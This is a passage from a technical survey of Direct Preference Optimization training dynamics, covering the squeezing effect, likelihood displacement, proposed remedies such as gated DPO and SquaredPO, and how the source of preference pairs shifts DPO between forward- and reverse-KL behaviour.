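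Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. When they varied only the quality of the rejected responses, DPO's performance changed little. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen responses need only be about as good as the model's own, and that after that, the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. The two results are compatible if the gap has to be informative but doesn't have to come from especially bad rejected responses. On either account, the benefit depends on how the two responses in a pair differ, and the sign of the gradient alone doesn't determine that.

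## Where the probability goes in a neural language model

If every response had its own logit, a DPO step on one pair would always make the chosen response more likely and leave the ratios between responses outside the pair unchanged. In real language models, both of these often fail to hold. During training, the chosen response can lose probability along with the rejected one, while a response outside the pair gains it. This can happen because a model uses the same parameters for all responses and writes each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a new softmax at every step.

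### Pushing down a single token

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (its context). Suppose the chosen response is "It is cheap and safe" and the rejected one is "It was cheap and safe". The word "It" contributes equally to both, so it cancels from the margin. The words "is" and "was" compete in the same softmax, so the calculation for whole responses applies here too. The logit for "is" rises, the logit for "was" falls, and the others don't change. After that, the contexts differ. The word "cheap" is only pushed up after "It is" and only pushed down after "It was", so the effects of these pushes on other tokens no longer cancel.

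Consider a context that only the rejected response reaches. Let $p_k$ be the probability of token $k$ there, and let $l$ be the rejected token. A step of strength $a$ against $\log p_l$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l = -a\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_k = a\,p_k \ \text{ for every other token}.$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase. For two such tokens, $j$ and $k$, the probability ratio $p_j/p_k$ is multiplied by $e^{a(p_j-p_k)}$, so the more probable token gains relative to the other.

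Here is what happens with four possible next tokens and $a = 1$:

| Update | "is" | "was" | "seems" | "remains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Push down "remains" | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Push down "is" | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
| Push down "remains" and push up "seems" | 0.526 | 0.219 | 0.238 | 0.016 |

In the second row, "remains" loses less than 0.04 in probability, but "is" gains almost 0.11. The rest of that gain comes from "was" and "seems", which were not rejected. In the third row, the rejected token is the most likely one, and all the others gain probability. The last row is an ordinary DPO step in a shared context, where "is" stays 2.4 times as likely as "was".

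For a small step, a token $k$ other than the rejected one gains probability exactly when

$$p_k + p_l > \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws give the same token, so it is large when the distribution is peaked. In the example it is 0.435, so when "remains" is the rejected token, "is" passes the test (0.65) and "was" fails (0.30). The most likely token other than the rejected one always passes. The remaining tokens are more likely to fail when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected token is less likely.

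The downward push on a token's logit also keeps almost its full strength as the token's probability approaches zero, whereas the upward push fades as the probability approaches one. The downward push weakens only when DPO's weight on the pair shrinks, which takes a very large gap between the two responses when $\beta$ is small.

None of this would lower the chosen response's probability if every context had its own logits. Training would raise the probability of the chosen response's tokens where the two responses diverge and in every later context. The chosen response can lose probability only if updates in other contexts affect its own contexts through shared parameters.

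### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this movement of probability towards the likeliest output the squeezing effect. To follow it between contexts, they approximate the effect of one training step in context $u$ on the log-probabilities in another context $o$ as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u).$$

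$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. $K$ measures how strongly a change to those logits carries over to the other context through shared parameters. $A$ converts a change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

They first tested a single downward push in a classifier with 50 classes. When all classes were about equally likely, the freed probability spread evenly. When the classifier was confident in a few classes and they pushed down the likeliest of them, the probability went to the other likely classes. But when they pushed down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$, the top class gained and all the others fell heavily, including ones that had been fairly likely. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes.

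They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts and random text. All of these lost probability during DPO, after at most a brief rise. To find where it went, they recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen responses. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For a 100-token response, the typical top token's probability would have risen from 32% to 53%.

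This is good evidence of concentration, but every context comes from the chosen response, so the sum isn't the log-probability of any response the model would write. The sum also doesn't separate the two halves of DPO's gradient. Wang and colleagues did separate them, and found no clear push from the negative half towards the final answers on UltraFeedback prompts.

Another experiment supports the idea that unlikely rejected responses contribute to the loss of probability. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one or ten epochs of supervised training on the chosen responses. The longer the supervised training, the faster the tracked responses lost probability during DPO. They attribute this to the model's more peaked distribution and the lower probability of the rejected responses when DPO begins.

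They also tried including the rejected responses in supervised training, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down unlikely responses. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, the probability of the most likely tokens then rose less during DPO, and the probability of other responses fell more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. But it had also trained on twice as many responses, which may explain some of the gain.

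*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the weight DPO gives the pair often doesn't shrink enough to make the rejected response's gradient negligible.

### When the chosen response loses probability

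Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment has one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contains a statement, and the model replies whether it agrees. After a round of supervised training, they ran DPO on a single pair of answers. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts:

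| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Squeezing after the responses diverge can't explain these results, because both tokens share one context and the softmax terms cancel. The explanation is in how the model computes its logits. The network turns the context into a vector $h$, and the logit of token $k$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_k$, its unembedding. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Each token's logit then changes by

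$$\Delta z_k = a\,\langle W_k,\; W_w - W_l\rangle.$$

Suppose the vectors have one dimension, from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Training on a preference for No over Never moves $h$ by $-1-(-2) = +1$, towards agreement. If No, Never and Yes start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, a step with $a = 1$ changes them to 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. The margin between No and Never has grown, as DPO is meant to make it, but much of No's probability has moved to Yes, its opposite.

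The example keeps the token vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues train them too, which gives the chosen token an extra upward push. They prove that the chosen token loses probability faster the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with $W_w - W_l$. How much any other token gains in log-probability depends on how well its vector aligns with $W_w - W_l$, not on how likely it already was. In the example, Yes gains probability even though No had more than eight times as much. Displacement can therefore move probability away from the mode, unlike squeezing, which moves it towards the mode.

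### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, the context vectors at every position matter too. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \Vert H_w\Vert^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula comes from a theorem in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient. These coefficients were mostly positive in real models, so the score sets them all to 1.

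To test the CHES score, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from different points in the score's distribution. The higher a set's score, the more displacement it caused. Sets with high scores sharply lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, while sets with low scores raised it. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final context vectors predicted the fall. CHES partly reflects length. Because context vectors nearly always have positive inner products, the score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one.

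In the most worrying result, DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from the model they were about to train and labelled refusals as better. If both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The starting models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on test prompts fell similarly.

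Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores eliminated the drop and made refusals more common. Adding a supervised loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less. The rejected responses were the model's own samples, so this failure didn't require data from another model or responses that were very unlikely at the start.

### Why the chosen response rises in some models

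Tajwar and colleagues found that training Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses, while training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. They suggest that the larger model had enough capacity to separate the responses, and that UltraFeedback's pairs differ more in meaning because the two responses in a pair often come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

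The comparison changes the model and the data together, so it can't show which mattered. The bandit experiment gives some support to the capacity explanation. With few prompts, training raised the probability of the chosen responses, but with many prompts it lowered their probability and raised that of responses outside the data. The CHES experiment supports the other explanation, since it varied the pairs while keeping the model and the number of pairs fixed.

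Under the gradient entanglement condition, a small DPO step lowers the probability of the chosen response when $\rho\,\Vert g_l\Vert > \Vert g_w\Vert$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Similar responses make $\rho$ larger. The gradients' lengths depend partly on how likely the tokens are. With respect to the logits, the gradient of a token's log-probability is close to zero when the token is nearly certain, but has a length of at least one when it is nearly impossible. Supervised training on the chosen responses shortens $g_w$, and DPO keeps $g_l$ long by making the rejected response less likely. Displacement can therefore begin partway through training, after the probability of the chosen response has risen for a while.

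### Remedies as tests of the mechanism

If pushing down unlikely responses causes the damage, pushing them down less as they become unlikely should prevent it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested this by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate stays near 1 while the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities is well above 0.1, and falls below 0.01 as that mean approaches zero.

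They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 Anthropic-HH pairs and measured these changes in log-probability:

| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

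Under plain DPO, the most likely tokens gained 5.85, so the overall pattern matches Ren and Sutherland's. DPO opened a much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses than the other methods did, so much of their improvement may come from stopping earlier. IPO has no gate and allows only a finite gap, yet it prevented most of the fall in the chosen response's probability. Comparing IPO with gated DPO is most informative because both happened to reach the same gap of 8.48. Gated DPO left the chosen response about two log units higher than IPO did, and unrelated responses about six units higher. The outcome therefore seems to depend on which rejected responses training continues to push down, as well as how far it pushes them.

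A second version of the gate weakens this interpretation somewhat. It uses a response's least likely tokens and reduces the rejected term by at most about 56%, but the chosen response still gained 1.30. A moderate reduction for most pairs might therefore work almost as well as a precise test for unlikely responses. However, DPO-Shift, which reduces the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, helped very little, although the size of that reduction depends on its settings.

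With Ren and Sutherland's remedy of including rejected responses in supervised training, the chosen response still fell by 12.20, but unrelated responses fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55.

Model size alone doesn't determine how severe the effect is. On Anthropic-HH, plain DPO lowered the chosen response by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. With the gate, the chosen response rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried. Language-model judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

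Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, instead weight the chosen and rejected gradients in inverse proportion to their norms. To first order, this raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's whenever $\rho < 1$. After a short early phase, it usually kept the chosen response's probability from falling in their experiments.

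The reweighting's effect on benchmark scores depended on how badly ordinary DPO had done. For Mistral-7B, the average score rose from 24.3 to 36.4, but the ordinary DPO run had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 25%. Most of the other methods tested reached about 36 without the reweighting, so it mainly made up for a failed run. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was half a point.

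### Changing the penalty

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the optimum of the objective. It starts from the result that DPO's loss can also be derived from a problem that applies the penalty only to responses in the data. With a KL penalty, each of those responses contributes $\pi \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is lowest when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}/e$. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in it, an optimal policy therefore gives each response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

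They replace the KL penalty with one built from $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, where $t = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This function is lowest at $t = 1$, so it doesn't favour such a fall. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, looks like DPO with the implicit reward $\beta \log t$ replaced by $\beta (\log t)/t$.

The change also makes a large reward margin much easier to reach. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value they used, DPO needs a log-ratio difference of 500 to reach a margin of 5. If the chosen response stays at its reference probability, SquaredPO reaches the same margin once the rejected response is about 107 times less likely than under the reference, a log-ratio difference of only 4.7. Raising the chosen response's probability adds very little to the margin, because its implicit reward can't exceed $\beta/e$. SquaredPO may therefore reduce displacement mainly because it stops lowering the probability of rejected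 responses much sooner.

In a four-epoch run with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, the chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed at about 51%. The two methods scored nearly the same on general benchmarks after one epoch. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on the penalty is necessary but not known to be sufficient, which is consistent with the chosen responses still losing some probability under SquaredPO.

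### Concentrating on the current mode and seeking the target's

Squeezing concentrates probability, but it doesn't seek the modes of $\pi^{\ast}$. The update for a rejected token depends only on which token it is, the strength of the push and the current probabilities, not on whether the tokens that gain probability are any good.

We can see the difference by applying only the downward push to the running example, as if its three responses were tokens in a context that only the rejected response reaches. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and the target at $\beta = 1$ is $(0.36, 0.48, 0.16)$. Pushing down C with $a = 1$ gives $(0.71, 0.26, 0.03)$. The evasive answer A gains probability because it was already the most likely, while the good answers, B and C, both lose probability. Pushing down A instead gives $(0.44, 0.44, 0.12)$, which is much closer to the target.

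The second push is also exactly a step down the reverse KL. In such a step, the changes to the logits differ only through the responses' current probabilities and their log-ratios $\log(\pi^{\ast}/p)$. If the target keeps the current proportions among all responses except the rejected one, the log-ratio is the same for all of them. The step then has the same form as the downward push, with strength

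$$a = \eta\,p_l\,D,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $D$ is the gap between the others' log-ratio and the rejected response's. In the example, the target keeps B three times as likely as C, so pushing down A meets this condition and pushing down C doesn't.

The agreement lasts only while the proportions are right. After the push on A, B is 3.7 times as likely as C. Further reverse KL steps would eventually correct this, because they depend on the target, but further pushes on A would increase the imbalance. Reverse KL's push also contains the factor $p_l$, so it fades as the rejected response becomes rare, whereas DPO's push lacks this factor. Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is very unlikely, where reverse KL's push would be close to zero.

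More loosely, the two kinds of concentration favour the same output whenever the current policy's most likely remaining response is also the target's. This is more common when supervised training has already made good answers likely, or when a large $\beta$ keeps the target close to the reference. Even then, DPO may not move towards that response. In the refusal experiment, refusing was the models' most common behaviour and the labels favoured it, yet training more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate.

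## How the source of the pairs changes the divergence

The result linking DPO to a forward KL assumes that the responses come from the reference policy, but often they don't. Many different models generated the responses in UltraFeedback, and online versions of DPO sample from the model they are training. We write $\mu$ for the distribution that produces the responses.

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an unrestricted policy has the same optimum for any $\mu$ that gives every response some probability. For a restricted policy, changing $\mu$ can move the solution from near the forward KL minimum to near the reverse KL minimum, or well past either.

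### Many responses from any source

Take the loss over $K$ responses again, but draw the responses from $\mu$. The labels and predictions keep their formulas. As $K$ grows, the sums in their denominators approach averages under $\mu$, and the gradient approaches that of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_r \Vert \mu_\pi), \qquad \mu_r(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta_r}, \qquad \mu_\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta_\pi}.$$

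This is still a forward KL, but generally not between the target and the policy. With $\beta_\pi = 1$, the two distributions are $\pi^{\ast}$ and $\pi$, each multiplied by $\mu/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and renormalized. That factor disappears for every policy only if $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Otherwise, the loss gives extra weight to responses that $\mu$ produces more often than the reference policy does.

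In the running example, the restricted policy has probabilities proportional to $(0.6,\, 0.3e^{t},\, 0.1e^{-t})$, and the forward KL is smallest at $t \approx 0.35$. If $\mu$ produces A, B and C equally often, still with $\beta = 1$, the reweighted target is $(0.16, 0.42, 0.42)$. B and C are equally likely under this target, and the policy can raise one only by lowering the other, so the best fit is $t = 0$ and training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

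Now suppose we sample the responses from the policy itself, drawing a fresh sample at every step. Training then settles at $t \approx 0.62$, the value that minimizes the reverse KL, even though the loss at each step is a forward KL. The case of two responses shows why.

### Two responses and a variance

Let $g(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi^{\ast}(y))$ be the policy's error in log-probability. The implicit rewards of $\pi^{\ast}$ differ by exactly the true reward differences, so a pair's margin misses the true difference by $\beta[g(y) - g(y')]$. DPO's expected loss on the pair is, up to a constant, the divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. When the margin and the reward difference are both small, this is approximately

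$$\frac{\beta^2}{8}\big[g(y) - g(y')\big]^2.$$

The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. If both responses come from $\mu$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^{\ast}(y)}\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The approximation replaces the logistic loss with a parabola. At a margin of 1, the logistic loss still has 79% of the curvature it has at zero, but at a margin of 3 it has only 18%.

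Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi^{\ast}$ doesn't change the variance, so whether the loss behaves like a forward or a reverse KL near zero depends on where $\mu$ places its probability mass.

### Why pairs from the current policy give reverse KL

Hold $\mu$ fixed and differentiate half the variance with respect to the policy's parameters:

$$\nabla\, \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_\mu[g] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(g - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g])\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

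Now set $\mu$ to the current policy. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so the term with $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]$ disappears and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi^{\ast}}\,\nabla\log\pi\right] = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^{\ast}).$$

When pairs are freshly sampled from the current policy, DPO's gradient is therefore approximately $\beta^2/2$ times the gradient of the reverse KL. The same expansion for $K$ responses gives a factor of $\beta^2(K-1)/K$. So for on-policy responses and small margins, comparing more responses changes the size of the expected step but not its direction.

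*VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) published this identity before DPO existed, for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated posterior. It defines the log-variance loss as half the variance of the log-ratio under any sampling distribution, and proves that the loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL when the samples come from the model being fitted. With two samples, the estimate of this loss is a quarter of the squared difference between their log-ratios, which matches the small-margin DPO loss up to a constant factor. Each sample acts as a baseline for the other, which reduces gradient noise.

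They stress that $\mu$ must be set to the policy only after differentiating. In code, this means treating the sampled responses as constants. Otherwise training could also lower the variance by changing which responses the policy samples. A policy that always gave the same response would have zero variance, however far it was from the target.

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) derive a related result for preference losses by expanding DPO's loss around a margin of zero. This separates the loss into a term that rewards agreement with the labels and a squared penalty on the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. With on-policy pairs, the gradient of the penalty is proportional to that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Their result concerns only the penalty, and adding the preference term replaces the reference in this divergence with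 the tilted target.

When the pairs come from a fixed source, the penalty is different. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) shows that with reference pairs, the penalty in IPO, the squared-error alternative to DPO, is the variance of that log-ratio under the reference policy. Tang and colleagues give an example in which minimizing such a penalty can fail to reduce the KL divergence. The reference is a mixture of three Gaussians, the policy is a shifted copy of it, and the samples come from a different mixture. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero when the shift is zero, but the squared penalty also has local minima at shifts far from zero, where gradient descent can end up.

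They found a milder form of this in a language model trained to summarize. With a large $\beta$, the squared penalty on the offline data and the KL divergence from the reference rose and fell together. With a small $\beta$, the squared penalty grew quickly and was a much weaker indicator of the KL divergence.

Most systems reuse a batch of responses for several updates, so the pairs are slightly out of date. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, derives the exact effect for a squared loss in a reinforcement learning setting where the responses come from older checkpoints and the sampler $\mu$ is also the reference. When the gradient of the regularized reward is written as an average over the sampler's responses, each response has an extra weight of $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\pi$ is the policy. The squared loss omits this weight, so the two gradients agree when the policy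 equals the sampler and differ more as training moves the policy away from it. Zhang notes that the two objectives can have different optima when the model is restricted.

The identity needs no small-margin approximation for IPO, because IPO's loss is already a square. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove that the expected gradient of online IPO equals that of self-play, in which the policy maximizes its chance of beating a frozen copy of itself, minus a reverse KL penalty to the reference. Each step therefore reduces a reverse KL to a target, but that target changes with the opponent. The target is fixed for online DPO, since they prove that $\pi^{\ast}$ is a stationary point under Bradley-Terry, as it is for offline DPO.

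### The running example with other sources

The solutions below are for DPO's exact logistic loss at $\beta = 1$, with enough judgments of each pair to determine its true preference probability. The result for reference pairs is the one derived earlier.

| Source of the pairs | $t$ | (A, B, C) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A against C | −1 | (0.61, 0.11, 0.28) | 0.426 | 0.316 |
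| Every pair equally often | 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.121 | 0.123 |
| Reference policy | 0.31 | (0.55, 0.38, 0.07) | 0.101 | 0.094 |
| Current policy | 0.59 | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| Only A against B | 1 | (0.41, 0.56, 0.03) | 0.172 | 0.099 |

With on-policy pairs, DPO comes close to the reverse KL solution, $t = 0.62$. The logistic loss causes the remaining gap, since a squared loss with on-policy pairs gives $t = 0.62$, exactly as the identity predicts. The same squared loss with pairs from the reference policy gives $t = 1/3$, close to the forward KL solution.

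A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* helps explain the movement. If each response has its own parameter, a small step makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning, averaged over the responses it is paired with in the data, is higher than the policy predicts. At $t = 0.59$, B's true chance of beating A is 73% and the policy predicts 64%, so these pairs push B's probability up. B's true chance of beating C is 50% and the policy predicts 76%, so those pairs push it down.

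The balance depends on how often B is compared with A and with C. Among reference pairs with two different responses, 67% compare A with B and 11% compare B with C. When the pairs come from the policy at $t = 0.59$, the shares are 84% and 8%. As C becomes rarer, the pairs include fewer of the comparisons that would restore its probability.

With only A–B pairs, no comparison keeps B from gaining probability at C's expense. The solution at $t = 1$ is sharper than the reverse KL solution and gives C about half as much probability. With only A–C pairs, C gets more than its target probability and B gets less than a quarter of its own. Minimizing KL to $\pi^{\ast}$ in either direction would not produce that policy. The labels are perfect in both sets of pairs.

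At $\beta = 0.1$, on-policy pairs lead to $t \approx 10$, the same as the reverse KL solution, whereas reference pairs lead to 3.13. Both kinds of pairs make C very rare, but on-policy training reduces its probability to less than one in a billion, although the target gives it 25%. On-policy training matches reverse KL here even though the margins are not small, because both solutions depend almost entirely on A and B once C has nearly disappeared.

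Many online systems train in rounds, each time sampling a large batch from the current model and training on it to completion. If every round keeps the original reference policy, $t$ in the example is 0.31 after the first round, then 0.47, 0.54 and 0.57, approaching the on-policy solution of 0.59. The first round is ordinary DPO on reference pairs, so refreshing the data once closes more than half the gap between ordinary DPO and the on-policy solution.

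### Changing the sampler to match the reward objective

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that on-policy sampling alone doesn't align DPO's gradient with that of the regularized reward. DPO compares preference probabilities, while the regularized reward depends on reward differences. The sigmoid converts these differences into probabilities, and its slope is small for pairs with large margins, so DPO gives these pairs too little weight.

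Their theoretical method compensates by sampling such pairs more often. Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from the policy. Others combine a sample from the policy tilted towards high implicit rewards with one from the policy tilted towards low implicit rewards. Using both kinds makes a pair with margin $m$ more common by a factor proportional to $1 + \cosh m$. The slope of the sigmoid at $m$ is $1/(2 + 2\cosh m)$, so the two factors cancel. The gradient is then proportional to that of the regularized reward, apart from an error that is second-order in the difference between the true and implicit rewards.

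That error can be large. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the corrected sampler settles at $t \approx 0.54$, which is further from the reverse KL solution than the 0.59 reached with plain on-policy pairs. The restricted policy can never match all the rewards, so the second-order error remains even at the end of training. The correction should work better when the model can come close to its target.

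Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version on Llama-3.1-8B, using a strong reward model in place of human judges. They collected new pairs either after each pass through the data or after every training step. In both settings, their sampler reached a higher reward at a lower KL divergence from the reference than the alternatives they tried. When they collected pairs after each pass, it also reduced annotation and computing costs by more than 40%.

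### Experiments that measure reward

Comparing methods by plotting reward against KL from the reference favours a reverse KL fit, because the regularized reward equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^{\ast})$. If the reward is the one that generated the labels, a policy with higher reward and lower KL from the reference must be closer to the target in reverse KL, but it may be further away in forward KL. In the running example, moving from reference pairs to on-policy pairs lowers the reverse KL from 0.094 to 0.085 but raises the forward KL from 0.101 to 0.111.

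This affects how to interpret the on-policy experiments of Tajwar and colleagues. For each prompt, they sampled several responses from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and trained on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked responses. In the bandit problem, on-policy IPO learned faster than offline IPO and ended with a higher reward, whether the best tokens were common or rare under the reference policy.

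The results for language models rewarded for length depended more on the task. When the goal was the shortest response, on-policy DPO did best, beating offline DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. All methods did about equally well when the goal was a length near the data's average. This fits the paper's general finding that fresh samples help most when the model is initially unlikely to produce the best responses.

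These results show that the policy reaches high rewards more quickly with on-policy pairs. Tajwar and colleagues measured reward, distance from the reference and response length, so we can't tell whether the policy still gives several kinds of good response. The tasks, like those in their offline experiments, also didn't have several separate groups of good responses.

If a reward model ranks the pairs and the higher-scoring response always wins, the labels no longer reflect how much better that response is. Suppose the judge in the running example always prefers B and C to A and chooses between B and C at random. With reference pairs, the restricted policy still settles at a finite value, $t \approx 0.72$, because the A–C and B–C pairs counteract the rise of B. With on-policy pairs, those comparisons become rare too quickly to stop it, so $t$ grows without limit and the policy approaches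 always answering B. That is much more concentrated than the reverse KL solution for the actual rewards. Strong concentration in an online DPO run could therefore come from the labels as well as from the sampling.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) isolates the source of the pairs more cleanly. It trains online and offline versions of IPO with the same loss and the same set of hyperparameters, and changes only where the responses come from. Even with this control, the two versions have different optima, because each response's reward is its chance of being preferred to a response from the data source. This comparison, too, measures performance rather than divergence.

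Pan and colleagues held the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses constant and raised the quality of both, which improved performance. The gap can't explain this improvement, so the absolute quality of the responses also matters.

They also show that, for independent chosen and rejected responses, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss also minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_w) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_l) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

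where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Every term is a reverse KL, which might suggest that DPO is mode-seeking whatever the source. But the two objectives share only their unrestricted optimum, just as DPO and RLHF do. A restricted policy can minimize one without minimizing the other. Their experiments measure task performance, so they don't test which divergence describes the fit.

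### Results about the shape of the distribution

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how close a policy gets to the whole target distribution, because a collapsed policy can still earn a high reward. They study DPO in rounds, with a fixed reference policy and new pairs from the latest model. Each policy is the reference multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and they assume that some choice of weights gives the target.

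If each batch is large enough, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor in every round, because a policy closer to the target produces more informative pairs. But if a learner has only $n$ pairs from the starting policy, its forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\ast}\Vert\hat\pi)$, shrinks at best in proportion to $1/n$ in the hardest cases, and the constant is large when the starting policy covers the target poorly.

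On-policy sampling can thus help a policy cover its target, even though each step approximately follows the reverse KL. This is possible because a model that can represent the target has the same optimum under both directions of the KL. The restricted model in the running example cannot represent its target, and on-policy pairs moved its solution away from the forward KL minimum. Kim and colleagues also trained language models and found that on-policy DPO outperformed the off-policy version and improved steadily from round to round.

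The one-step experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* also measures shape, since it tracks the probabilities of individual responses. But a single update can't show where repeated sampling leads. The paper's online algorithm also differs from Kim and colleagues' because it makes the latest model the new reference after every round.

Replacing the reference after each round moves the target, so the policy can become more concentrated without a mode-seeking fit. If an unrestricted policy reaches its target in every round, then after $n$ rounds its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{n r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. In the running example, ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ produce the much more concentrated target for $\beta = 0.1$. If there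 is a single best response, further rounds would move the policy toward producing only that response.

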